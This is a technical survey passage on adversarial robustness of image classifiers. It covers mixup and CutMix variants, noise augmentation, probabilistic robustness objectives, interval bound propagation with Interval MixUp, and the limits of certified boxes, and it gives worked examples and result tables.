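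The larger search volume that Bunk and colleagues credit for their improvement can explain only part of it. With a fixed mixing weight, the joint search reaches exactly the same box around the mixed image as mixing first and then attacking, because a weighted average of two changes of at most ε is itself a change of at most ε. The fixed-weight version still scored 48.2% under AutoAttack, against 47.1% for mixing first, so that part of the gain must come from how the search runs, such as its starting points. The joint search covers more only when the weight can change, in which case it covers a box swept along part of the segment.

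The swept box has positive volume, unlike the segment inside it. Searching for the worst mixing weight with fixed endpoints would still miss the space around the segment. Bunk and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method of that kind. Mixing hidden states as well changed the robust accuracy of their networks by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### CutMix and robust overfitting

The largest gain came from CutMix, which doesn't use segments. It replaces a rectangle in one image with the matching part of another, so every pixel comes entirely from one image or the other. The result is a corner of the box that has the two images at opposite corners, whereas mixup's blends lie on the diagonal between them.

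Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues added CutMix to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021). They tested their networks at a radius of 8/255 with attacks from AutoAttack and another strong attack, MultiTargeted. Their largest network reached 60.07% robust accuracy, compared with 57.17% when they used only the usual padding and random cropping. The 60.07% was a record at the time for training without extra data. On a smaller network, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 percentage points, while mixup raised it by 0.91.

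In both cases, control over the ball comes from the inner search of adversarial training. That search covers boxes around training images, but the tests use boxes around new images, and protection often fails to carry over. Bunk and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks can withstand their training attack on nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 training images, yet typically score below 50% on attacked test images.

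Rebuffi and colleagues studied how this gap grows during training. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. CutMix prevented the fall but, on its own, barely raised the best score reached during training. That score improved more when they also averaged the network's weights over many training steps.

Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation is that averaging works best when it combines versions of the network that are equally robust but make different mistakes. They compared three versions from a single CutMix run that had similar overall robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each version failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly under attack. They also found that averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks improved results, which supports this explanation.

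Mixup worked best with α = 0.2, which places most mixed images close to an original. Larger values, which place more of them near the middle of the segments, steadily lowered robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine image detail that adversarial training needs, while pasting preserves it within each patch.

Other extensions of mixup expand its line segments into regions with volume. Noisy mixup adds random noise, MultiMix mixes many examples, and Interval MixUp uses bounds on boxes.

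## Training on samples from hulls, noise and balls

Mixup trains on segments because it mixes two examples at a time. Mixing a whole batch gives samples from a convex hull instead. Random noise can also move samples off the segments, either as a partner for mixing or as a small change to each image. All of these methods provide training pressure, but they differ in where their samples fall and how they label them.

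### MultiMix: averaging a whole batch

Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, mix all the images of a batch at once. One step of their method, MultiMix, runs as follows:

1. Run a batch of m = 128 images through every layer of the network except the last. This gives each image an embedding zᵢ, a list of features.
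2. Draw m weights wᵢ from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1. Its density is proportional to the product of all wᵢ^(α−1), so with two weights it reduces to mixup's Beta(α, α).
3. Form the mixed embedding z̃ = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ and the soft label ỹ = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 mixed embeddings, run the last layer on each, and minimize the average cross-entropy loss.

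Each set of weights gets its own α, drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2. Half of the batches skip these steps and use ordinary mixup on pixels.

Mixing embeddings takes less compute than mixing pixels, because a mixed embedding passes through only the last layer, while a mixed image has to pass through the entire network. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, MultiMix processed 1,160 images per second, compared with 1,170 for ordinary training. Earlier researchers had found little benefit from mixing more than two or three images in pixel space, but Venkataramanan and colleagues found that mixing in deeper layers gave better accuracy. They suggest that averages of embeddings stay closer to realistic data than averages of pixels do.

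Here are their results for a ResNet-18. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and AlignMixup is an earlier method that mixes pairs of embeddings after aligning their spatial features. The attacks use a radius of 8/255 for FGSM and 4/255 for PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.41% | 76.69% | 56.49% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
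| Manifold Mixup | 97.00% | 80.00% | 59.31% | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| AlignMixup | 97.06% | 81.71% | 66.85% | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| MultiMix | 97.07% | 81.82% | 67.11% | 45.9% | 5.8% |
| Dense MultiMix | 97.09% | 81.93% | 68.44% | 45.9% | 7.1% |

Dense MultiMix mixes separately at each position in the image and gives more weight to positions where the object is likely to be visible. Both versions improve accuracy, but neither withstands PGD, even at half the usual radius. AlignMixup comes within 0.3 percentage points of MultiMix's accuracy on all three datasets while mixing only pairs, so most of the gain doesn't require sampling from a hull.

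MultiMix mixes embeddings just before the last layer, which limits what it can control. The last layer is affine, so the class scores of a mixed embedding are the weighted average of the scores of its 128 images. If this layer assigns a set of embeddings to one class, it also assigns their convex hull to that class. A triangle with correct edges and a wrong centre is therefore impossible in embedding space. It is still possible in pixel space because of the earlier layers, which turn pixels into embeddings, but those layers receive no mixed images in a MultiMix step.

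The hull of 128 embeddings has at most 127 dimensions, but the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 features. The hull therefore has no volume in that feature space and is not a region in the strict sense.

### Most of a hull lies far from its corners

Sampling from a hull doesn't mean that the samples spread out between the data points. Suppose the m points xᵢ are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ. The mixed point differs from μ by Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ). In the average squared length of this sum, the terms that involve two different points vanish, which leaves

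E‖x̃ − μ‖² = E‖x − μ‖² · E[Σᵢ wᵢ²]

For Dirichlet weights, E[wᵢ²] = (α+1) / (m(mα+1)). Adding up the m terms gives the factor by which mixing shrinks the mean squared distance from the centre:

(α+1) / (mα+1)

With m = 128 and α = 1, the factor is 2/129 and its square root is 0.12, so a typical mixed point is 12% as far from the centre as a typical data point. The table's last column gives the number of equally weighted examples that would produce the same shrinkage.

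| α, with m = 128 | Distance from the centre, relative to a data point | Equivalent number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 86 |
| 1 | 12% | 65 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 43 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 13 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 94% | 1.1 |

MultiMix uses the range covered by the first three rows. Its labels shrink by the same factor, because MultiMix averages them with the same weights. With ten equally common classes, each class receives 10% of the soft label on average, with a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points, so most of these labels give little information about which class the point belongs to.

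Small values of α bring the samples back towards the data, but only by giving most of the weight to a few examples. When the weights are fixed and Σᵢ wᵢ² = 1/4, a mixed point typically lies half as far from the centre as a data point. This sum can't exceed the largest weight, so one example must then carry at least a quarter of the weight. In high dimensions, the parts of a hull far from its centre therefore lie close to its corners, edges and other small faces.

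The crowding comes from how the hull's volume is distributed, not from a defect of the Dirichlet distribution. If the 128 points are in general position, α = 1 samples their hull uniformly, and the share of the hull in which any example has a weight of at least 1/4 is below 128 · (3/4)¹²⁷, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Uniform sampling would therefore almost never reach the parts near the data, and a volume constraint on the hull would do very little to control the classifier on inputs that resemble any one image.

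MultiMix may improve accuracy by bringing embeddings of the same class closer together and spreading the embeddings as a whole more evenly. Venkataramanan and colleagues observed both effects on CIFAR-100 test images, where a measure of the distance between embeddings of the same class fell from 3.02 with ordinary training to 1.27 with MultiMix. They argue that accuracy improves because more mixed examples give a better approximation of the expected risk. This is less plausible, because the expected risk is an average over future inputs, and blends of 128 examples near the batch average are not typical of those inputs. The number of examples does matter, since mixing all 128 gave between 1 and 1.8 percentage points more accuracy than mixing pairs.

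### ζ-mixup: many examples, one of them dominant

Abhishek, Brown and Hamarneh (2022), in *Multi-Sample ζ-mixup*, take the opposite approach to the weights. They argue that a network should behave linearly only near its training examples, so mixed images should stay close to real ones. Their method puts N examples in random order and gives the example in position s the weight

w_s = s^(−γ) / C, where C = 1^(−γ) + 2^(−γ) + … + N^(−γ)

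The soft label uses the same weights. When γ is at least 1.72865, the first weight exceeds the sum of the others, however many examples are mixed. With 25 examples and γ = 2.8, the first three weights are 80%, 12% and 4%. By the calculation above, such a mixture typically lies 81% as far from the centre as a data point. Its distance from its main example is about 16% of the typical distance between two examples.

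The dominant weight also makes the label easier to justify, because a mixture that is 80% one image will usually still show that image's object, and the soft label gives at least 80% to its class. A dominant weight therefore reduces the risk of manifold intrusion, where a mixture looks like a class missing from its label.

Abhishek and colleagues tested ζ-mixup with three values of γ on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the error was 5.48% with ordinary training, 4.68% with mixup and between 4.42% and 4.67% with ζ-mixup. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 23.33%, 21.85% and between 21.28% and 21.50%. When Venkataramanan and colleagues reran ζ-mixup, it was less accurate than Manifold Mixup on CIFAR-10 (96.26% against 97.00%) and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100. Under their PGD attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 2.0%.

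For a fixed γ, ζ-mixup always uses the same weights and changes only their order. A batch of N examples therefore yields at most N! mixtures, which is a finite set of points. Although ζ-mixup combines many examples, it covers less of their hull than mixup covers of the segment between two examples.

### Boundary thickness and noisy mixup

Mixing with random noise can reach a region of positive volume. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose this as a way to thicken decision boundaries. For a segment from x_r to x_s, let g be the probability of the class predicted at x_r minus that of the class predicted at x_s. Boundary thickness is the length on which g stays within a window from a to b, averaged over many segments:

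Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · (share of the segment on which a < g < b) ]

In their experiments, x_r is a training image and x_s an adversarial example made from it, with a = 0 and b = 0.75. The thickness is then the distance over which the network goes from fairly confident to undecided. If a = 0, b = 1 and x_s is the nearest point on the boundary, the smallest such distance over the dataset equals the margin, which is the distance from the closest data point to the boundary.

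Thickness and margin can differ a great deal. For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w, the thickness with these settings is 1.95/‖w‖, provided the segment is long enough to cross the whole window. Doubling w and the offset halves the thickness without changing any decision. Thickness therefore depends on how gradually the probabilities change as well as on where the boundary lies. Mixup's soft labels can increase thickness by making the network less confident, even if they remove no errors in a ball around an image.

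Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that networks with thicker boundaries tended to be more robust. Across several CIFAR-10 networks, mixup gave the thickest boundaries, followed by ordinary training and then training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Accuracy on corrupted images followed the same order. Among adversarially trained networks, thickness distinguished the more robust from the less robust, but the average margin did not.

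Noisy mixup adds a class called "NONE" to mixup. With some probability, it replaces one of the two images with pure noise labeled "NONE". A mixture of 70% cat and 30% noise then has the soft label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "NONE". If the noise is uniform over all possible images, any point in pixel space lies on a segment from the cat image to some noise image. The sampled set therefore has positive volume, though the samples cover it very unevenly.

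The table compares the two methods on a ResNet-18. "Corrupted" refers to 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog. The transferred attack uses adversarial examples computed on a different network.

| Dataset and training | Unmodified | Corrupted | Transferred attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% | 25.7% |
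| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 1.5% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, noisy mixup lowers accuracy on unmodified images by 1.6 percentage points and raises it on corrupted images by 5.1. On CIFAR-100, the loss is 6.1 points and the gain only 1.2. Yang and colleagues expect a more robust network to lose some accuracy on unmodified images, and their own adversarial training on CIFAR-100 reached only 57.6% on them. The PGD results are harder to interpret because they varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and because a stronger attack such as AutoAttack might lower them further.

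### Random noise within a small ball

Noise augmentation is a form of vicinal risk minimization that adds a small random change δ to each training image, so the samples stay close to the data. Robey and colleagues trace noise augmentation to a 1992 paper by Holmström and Koistinen. If δ is uniform over a ball or box, the samples come from the entire ball or box around the image.

Noise augmentation gives every noisy copy the full label of its original image, even at the edge of the ball, whereas noisy mixup would reduce the label as the noise grows. A constant label is reasonable for small balls but harder to justify for larger ones. For example, two boxes of radius 8/255 overlap only if the images at their centres differ by at most 16/255 in every brightness value, so their labels can conflict only for near-duplicates from different classes.

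*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training methods on 229 networks, shows how much of the box this technique controls. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of radius 0.03, about 8/255, correctly classified 99.12% of random noisy copies of the test images it got right without noise. With ordinary training, the figure was 97.64%. The noise-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%.

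### Why random draws miss rare errors

Both results can hold for the same network because small changes add up under an attack but mostly cancel under random noise. In the earlier example, the score depends equally strongly on all 3,072 brightness values. If the class changes once the score has moved by a tenth of the largest amount the box allows, an attacker needs only a tenth of the permitted change in each value. Under uniform noise, the standard deviation of the total change is about 1% of that largest amount, so the score would have to land 9.6 standard deviations from its mean for the class to change.

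The misclassified share of the box is then below 10⁻²⁰. A training run of 200 passes over CIFAR-10, with one noisy copy per image in each pass, draws 10 million points, and almost certainly none of them fall in the misclassified region. Training on these points may still move the boundary.

Random draws estimate averages well. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that the error of an estimate from M draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, whatever the dimension. But the average barely changes when a tiny part of the ball has a very high loss.

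Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), make this difference measurable with a scale between the two extremes. For a number q of at least 1, they compute

( E over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)^q )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose the loss is 10 on one millionth of the ball and 0.1 everywhere else. The average is 0.10001, but the value rises to 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100. A thousand random draws would miss the high-loss part 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of 0.1 for every q.

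Rice and colleagues therefore estimate the value by searching for high losses gradually. They begin with random points in the ball and then sample from distributions that favour high-loss points more and more strongly, using the gradient to move between them. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. For boxes of radius 0.03 around CIFAR-10 images, they obtained these losses:

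| Training | Average | q = 1,000, random draws | q = 1,000, guided sampling | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 1.216 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.756 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.733 | 0.761 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on noise has the lowest average loss, but PGD finds points where its loss is 35 times that average. The adversarially trained network has the highest average loss, but its loss at the points PGD finds is only about twice that average. Even at q = 1,000, random draws give fairly similar values for the three networks, while guided sampling gives very different ones.

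### Objectives between the average and the maximum

The same scale can serve as a training objective. On MNIST, with boxes of radius 0.3, Rice and colleagues trained one network on random estimates at q = 1,000 and another on guided ones. The loss under PGD was 3.488 with random estimates and 1.646 with guided estimates, compared with 7.363 for noise augmentation and 0.270 for adversarial training. At q = 10, guided sampling did worse than random sampling. Training was difficult on CIFAR-10 because of the number of samples required. When Robey and colleagues ran the method on that dataset, accuracy under PGD was only 3.24%.

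Robey and colleagues chose a scale with a more direct meaning, the share ρ of the ball that the objective may ignore. They penalize the smallest loss level that the network exceeds on at most a share ρ of the ball. With ρ = 0.01, this is the highest loss that remains after discarding the worst 1%. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, requiring this level to be zero limits errors to at most a share ρ of the ball's volume.

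That loss level is hard to minimize directly, so they minimize an upper bound, the average loss over the worst share ρ of the ball. This quantity is known in finance as the conditional value at risk, and it equals

min over t of t + (1/ρ) · E over δ of max(ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − t, 0)

For each image, the algorithm draws several random changes and adjusts the threshold t until about a fraction ρ of the losses are above it. It then updates the network to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed t. Finding t is a convex problem, unlike finding the worst point in a ball.

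However, the samples are still drawn at random. With 20 draws per image and ρ = 0.01, the chance that at least one falls in the worst 1% is 18%. Random draws will almost never find errors that occupy a 10⁻²⁰ share of the region, which is consistent with the method's near-zero accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the method reached 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for adversarial training.

A third approach uses attacks to limit the volume of misclassified inputs. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes AT-PR, which looks for the adversarial example with the largest ball of errors around it. Training on that example should remove more misclassified volume than training on an isolated error with a higher loss. In practice, AT-PR starts PGD from many points and chooses among the adversarial examples it finds.

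Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in *PRBench*. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The third column covers only test images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The fourth column is the third multiplied by the accuracy on unmodified images, which gives the approximate share of all test images that pass.

| Training | Unmodified images | Right on at least 99% of the box | Same, out of all test images | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
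|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Worst random draws | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 44.01% | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% | 30 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves the volume constraint "for free" and that there may be little practical need for methods that target it specifically. That conclusion depends on which images one counts. In the third column, adversarial training does far better than noise augmentation. In the fourth, noise augmentation comes first and adversarial training last, because the adversarially trained network misclassifies more images to begin with.

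The choice of denominator also explains an apparent contradiction with Robey and colleagues, whose method did better than adversarial training on the volume constraint. They counted all test images, which Zhang and colleagues consider an inconsistency. Dividing Robey and colleagues' figures by each network's accuracy on unmodified images reverses the order, giving about 94% for their method and 98% for adversarial training. Counting only the images the network classifies correctly isolates what happens inside the boxes, but the count over all images is more relevant to a user who doesn't know in advance which images those are.

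Adversarial training has a clearer advantage outside the box it trains on. When Zhang and colleagues increased the noise radius from 0.03 to 0.12, the share of noisy copies classified correctly fell to 70.48% for the network trained on uniform noise and to 94.85% for the adversarially trained one. Noise augmentation generalizes better from training to test images, with a gap between them of 4.83 percentage points within the original radius, compared with 11.4 for adversarial training.

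AT-PR is nearly as accurate as adversarial training under attack and 2.5 points more accurate on unmodified images, but it takes more than five times the computing time. The more recent *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* replaces the search for a single point with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step and so samples many high-loss points in the ball. Zhang and colleagues weight these points to correct for the bias towards high losses, then use them to maximize a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer. Because the method estimates this bound from samples, training with it does not certify the ball.

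## Bounding every point of a box

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for each class score that holds at every point of a box, which random sampling and gradient attacks don't do. ApproxLine uses the same arithmetic on the pieces of a segment that it encloses in boxes. IBP usually starts from a box of pixel changes around an image, so its proofs cover a region with positive volume.

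### From a box of inputs to bounds on the scores

IBP describes a box by its centre μ and its radius r, which lists half the box's width in each coordinate. For the usual box around an image x, the centre is x and every entry of r is ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out the rules for moving a box through a network, which Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2018:

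1. An affine layer with weights W and offset b turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because the highest output combines the top of the range for each positive weight with the bottom of the range for each negative weight.
2. Each unit's value now lies between its centre minus its radius and its centre plus its radius. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of this range gives the new range.
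3. The next layer starts from the centre and radius of the new range. After the last layer, every class score has a lower and an upper bound.

If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all other classes, the network classifies every point of the box correctly. The computation takes two passes through the network, about twice the work of an ordinary prediction.

Bounding each class score separately can fail to prove a prediction that bounding the difference between scores would prove. Suppose the scores of classes A and B are 2h and h, where h is a hidden unit that ranges from 1 to 3. A's score then lies between 2 and 6 and B's between 1 and 3, so the ranges overlap. But A's lead over B is exactly h, which is at least 1. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore defines IBP as bounding the lead of the correct class over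 each rival. Subtracting the two rows of the last weight matrix before taking absolute values gives the correct range for the lead.

In certified training, the loss is the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores, which combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all other classes. No point in the box can have a higher loss. If the worst-case loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class gets more than half the probability even with these scores, so the whole box is certified.

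### How the bounds become loose

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU to x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The input box has centre (1, 0) and radius 0.1.

Each hidden unit has centre 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. ReLU leaves these positive values unchanged. The output has centre 1 − 1 = 0 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so IBP returns [−0.4, 0.4].

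The true range is half as wide. Both hidden units are positive throughout the box, so the output is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. An output of 0.4 would require the first hidden unit to be 1.2 and the second 0.8. Only the input (1, −0.2) produces that pair, and it lies outside the box. The pairs that the box can produce form a square standing on one corner, and IBP encloses it in an upright square with twice the area, an example of the wrapping effect.

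The bounds are still sound, but they can be too loose to prove that a box is classified correctly. Suppose the correct class's lead is the output plus 0.3. The true lead is then between 0.1 and 0.5, so the whole box is classified correctly. But IBP gives a range from −0.1 to 0.7, so the verifier has to return "unknown", which means the box may or may not contain errors. Estimating what share of the box is misclassified would require a description of the unsafe set.

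The looseness builds up from layer to layer. For two affine layers, the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. IBP's radius can be larger because taking absolute values in each layer prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. In the example, W₂W₁ is (0, −2) and |W₂||W₁| is (2, 2).

Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the width of the bounds grows like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W| in absolute value. For layers of 100 units in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, with random signs, ρ is 10. If we ignore the ReLUs, the IBP radius after three layers is 1,000 times the input radius, but the true radius is only about eight times as large as the input radius because most contributions cancel.

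Their experiments show similar growth. To save memory, they used IBP for part of the computation instead of CROWN, a more precise method. This shifted the output bounds by up to 5.6 on an MNIST network with four layers and by up to 792 on one with six.

ReLU adds another source of error when a unit's input range includes zero. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the output ranges from 0 to 1. IBP keeps only these two ranges, so it allows an input of −1 to go with an output of 1, although the true output is 0. The tightest convex description of the unit is a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which excludes that combination.

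CROWN uses straight lines above and below each ReLU and traces them back to the inputs. Because it records how units depend on the same inputs, it gives the exact range [−0.2, 0.2] in the example. A refinement, α-CROWN, tightens the bounds further by adjusting the slope of the lower line at each neuron. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part, for instance by treating the positive and negative cases of one ReLU separately. The combined verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the annual neural network verification competition from 2021 to 2024.

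### Training networks whose bounds are tight

Certified training instead changes the network so that simple bounds are good enough. Two networks can give the same outputs on a box and still have very different bounds. In the example, a single hidden unit h that computes x₂ + 1, followed by the output 2 − 2h, also gives −2x₂ throughout the box. The hidden unit has radius 0.1 and the output has radius 0.2, so IBP is exact. The worst-case loss pushes training towards networks like this one.

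It can also push too hard. Early in training the bounds are wide, and a loss that depends on them makes learning unstable. Trainers therefore combine two losses:

κ · (loss at the image) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss on the box)

In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. They lower κ to 0.5 and raise ε to its final value during the first half of training.

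Other methods make the loss less pessimistic. *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* describes a method that searches for an adversarial example and then propagates only a small box around it. TAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses IBP for the early layers and a gradient search for the later ones. The resulting losses are closer to the true worst case, but a low loss no longer proves anything about the full box, so a separate verifier has to check the full box after training.

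IBP remains the basis of this research and, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, has been at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training. That paper and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) add distillation, in which a network also learns from the outputs of a teacher network. In the second paper, the teachers are networks that withstand attacks in tests. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* uses multi-objective tuning, which looks for the best compromises between competing goals. This suits certified training, where settings that certify more images often reduce accuracy on unmodified ones.

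### Interval MixUp

Krukowski and colleagues combine IBP with mixup. Their system, SHIELD, learns a series of classification tasks one after another. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, produces a classifier for each task. One step of their training method, Interval MixUp, runs as follows:

1. Mix two images x_a and x_b with weights λ and 1−λ, as in mixup, to get x̃.
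2. Place a box around x̃ with radius ε′ = |2λ − 1|ε.
3. Use IBP to bound the class scores on this box. Compute the worst-case loss once with the label of x_a as the correct class and once with the label of x_b.
4. Add the two losses with weights λ and 1−λ, and combine the result with the ordinary mixup loss at x̃.

At a single point, weighting the two losses is the same as using mixup's soft label. On a box, the weighted loss is stricter because each label has its own worst-case scores. For two classes, widening the range of one class's lead over the other always raises the combined loss. The loss is lowest when the network gives x_a's class the probability λ at every point of the box.

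The boxes shrink towards the middle of the segment. The radius is 0.8ε at λ = 0.9 and 0.2ε at λ = 0.6. At the midpoint, where the class is supposed to change, the box is a single point, so Interval MixUp controls the network only on the line, as mixup does. The volume shrinks much faster than the radius. For images with 3,072 values, the box at λ = 0.99 has about 10⁻²⁷ of the volume of the box at an endpoint.

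Krukowski and colleagues chose this design because large boxes make the IBP loss hard to minimize, with unstable gradients and very loose bounds. They also consider large perturbations around points far from the data unnecessary and possibly harmful. Smaller boxes reduce the wrapping effect too. These are good reasons to keep the boxes small, and a wide box at the midpoint would require a nearly constant prediction where the decision boundary has to pass. But the design leaves the space between classes, away from the segments, almost as unconstrained as mixup does.

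They compared four ways of shrinking the radius, with one run each. On Split CIFAR-100, the linear rule gave 63.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and a cosine rule gave 58.9%. They had tuned the other settings for the linear rule, so the comparison favours it. All four rules shrink the boxes, so the comparison doesn't show what a constant radius would do.

The table shows their main results, averaged over all tasks after the system has learned the last one. The MNIST benchmarks alter the digits differently in each task, by rearranging the pixels or rotating the image. The two "Split" benchmarks divide the classes of a dataset among ten tasks. The network is told which task each image belongs to. The table includes standard deviations for the AutoAttack results where the paper gives them.

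| Benchmark | AutoAttack, IBP alone | AutoAttack, Interval MixUp | Unmodified, IBP alone | Unmodified, Interval MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 80.9% ± 1.2 | 80.1% ± 0.0 | 93.6% | 98.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 85.6% ± 0.0 | 82.9% ± 0.4 | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 60.9% | 63.1% ± 0.6 | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Split miniImageNet | 56.2% ± 0.4 | 57.9% ± 3.1 | 59.5% | 62.7% |

Interval MixUp raises accuracy on unmodified images on all four benchmarks. The results under AutoAttack are mixed, and each is an average over only two training runs with different random seeds. On Split miniImageNet, the gain of 1.7 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.1. On Rotated MNIST, the loss of 2.7 points is larger than the spread between runs, although two runs give only a rough estimate of it. The evidence for Interval MixUp is therefore much stronger on ordinary accuracy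 than on robustness.

Another experiment varied κ on Split CIFAR-100 to test whether the boxes matter. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.1% with κ = 0.5 and 56.6% with κ = 1, which removes the box loss and leaves mixup at single points. Without the box loss, the system also forgot much more of its earlier tasks, and its accuracy on unmodified images was 2.9 points lower. Some of the difference under attack probably comes from forgetting, so the experiment doesn't isolate the box loss's effect on robustness.

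IBP can also check the trained network. Krukowski and colleagues report verified accuracy, the share of test images for which the bounds prove that the whole box gets the correct class. Verified accuracy was significantly higher with Interval MixUp than with standard IBP training, and close to ordinary accuracy. These results come from the best models of a single seed. The training boxes were also small, with an ε of 0.005 on Split CIFAR-100, about a sixth of the common radius of 8/255.

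The proofs apply to boxes around individual test images. Interval MixUp trains on boxes around mixed images, but the classifier's behavior on those boxes is unproven unless someone checks them separately.

### What a certified box leaves out

Even a perfect certificate holds only for the set it describes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates are often presented as stronger protection than they provide. Certified regions are often so small that imperceptible changes can fall outside them.

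The choice of distance also affects which changes a certificate covers. A box of radius 8/255 includes images in which all 3,072 brightness values have changed by that amount, but it excludes an image in which a single value has changed by 9/255. The first change has a Euclidean length of about 55 times the box's radius, while the second is only slightly longer than the radius. A box certificate therefore covers all changes of Euclidean length up to 8/255, but not all longer ones.

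Converting a certificate in the other direction also weakens it. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, with brightness between 0 and 1, contains a box of radius only 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Neither shape is designed for rotations or shifts. Moving a picture by one pixel can change the brightness at a sharp edge by almost the full range while leaving the object recognizable. For text, Cullen and colleagues point to certificates based on edit distance, which counts changes to a sequence.

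A certificate also doesn't show that the predicted class is right. A classifier that returns the same class for every input is perfectly robust on every box but useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certified box, in which every point receives the same wrong class. Verified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers know the correct labels of the test images, but a user who receives a new image usually doesn't know its correct label.

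Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search. They worry that certification may amount to "security theater" if users relax other protections because of it. These objections concern how people interpret and use certificates and don't weaken the proofs. The guarantee still holds if the original image is classified correctly and the attacker stays within the certified box.

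### Corners in piecewise-linear networks

Certified accuracy is also lower than the data should allow. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, reports that the best deterministic methods for Euclidean balls had stayed at about 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on unmodified images. Yet the classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for perfect robust classification at the radii researchers usually certify.

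Leino attributes part of this gap to the shape of ReLU networks. The analysis concerns Lipschitz certificates, which cover a ball of radius ε if the predicted class leads by more than εL. For example, a classifier could assign one class where max(x₁, x₂) is negative and the other where it is positive. The boundary between the classes has a right-angled corner at the origin, and L is 1. The certificate for the positive class therefore succeeds where the function is above ε, and the edge of that region also has a right-angled corner.

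The points at Euclidean distance ε from the boundary form a rounded arc near the corner, so they don't follow that shape. The input (0.8ε, 0.8ε) is about 1.13ε from the boundary, so its ε-ball is safe. But the function's value there is only 0.8ε, so the certificate fails.

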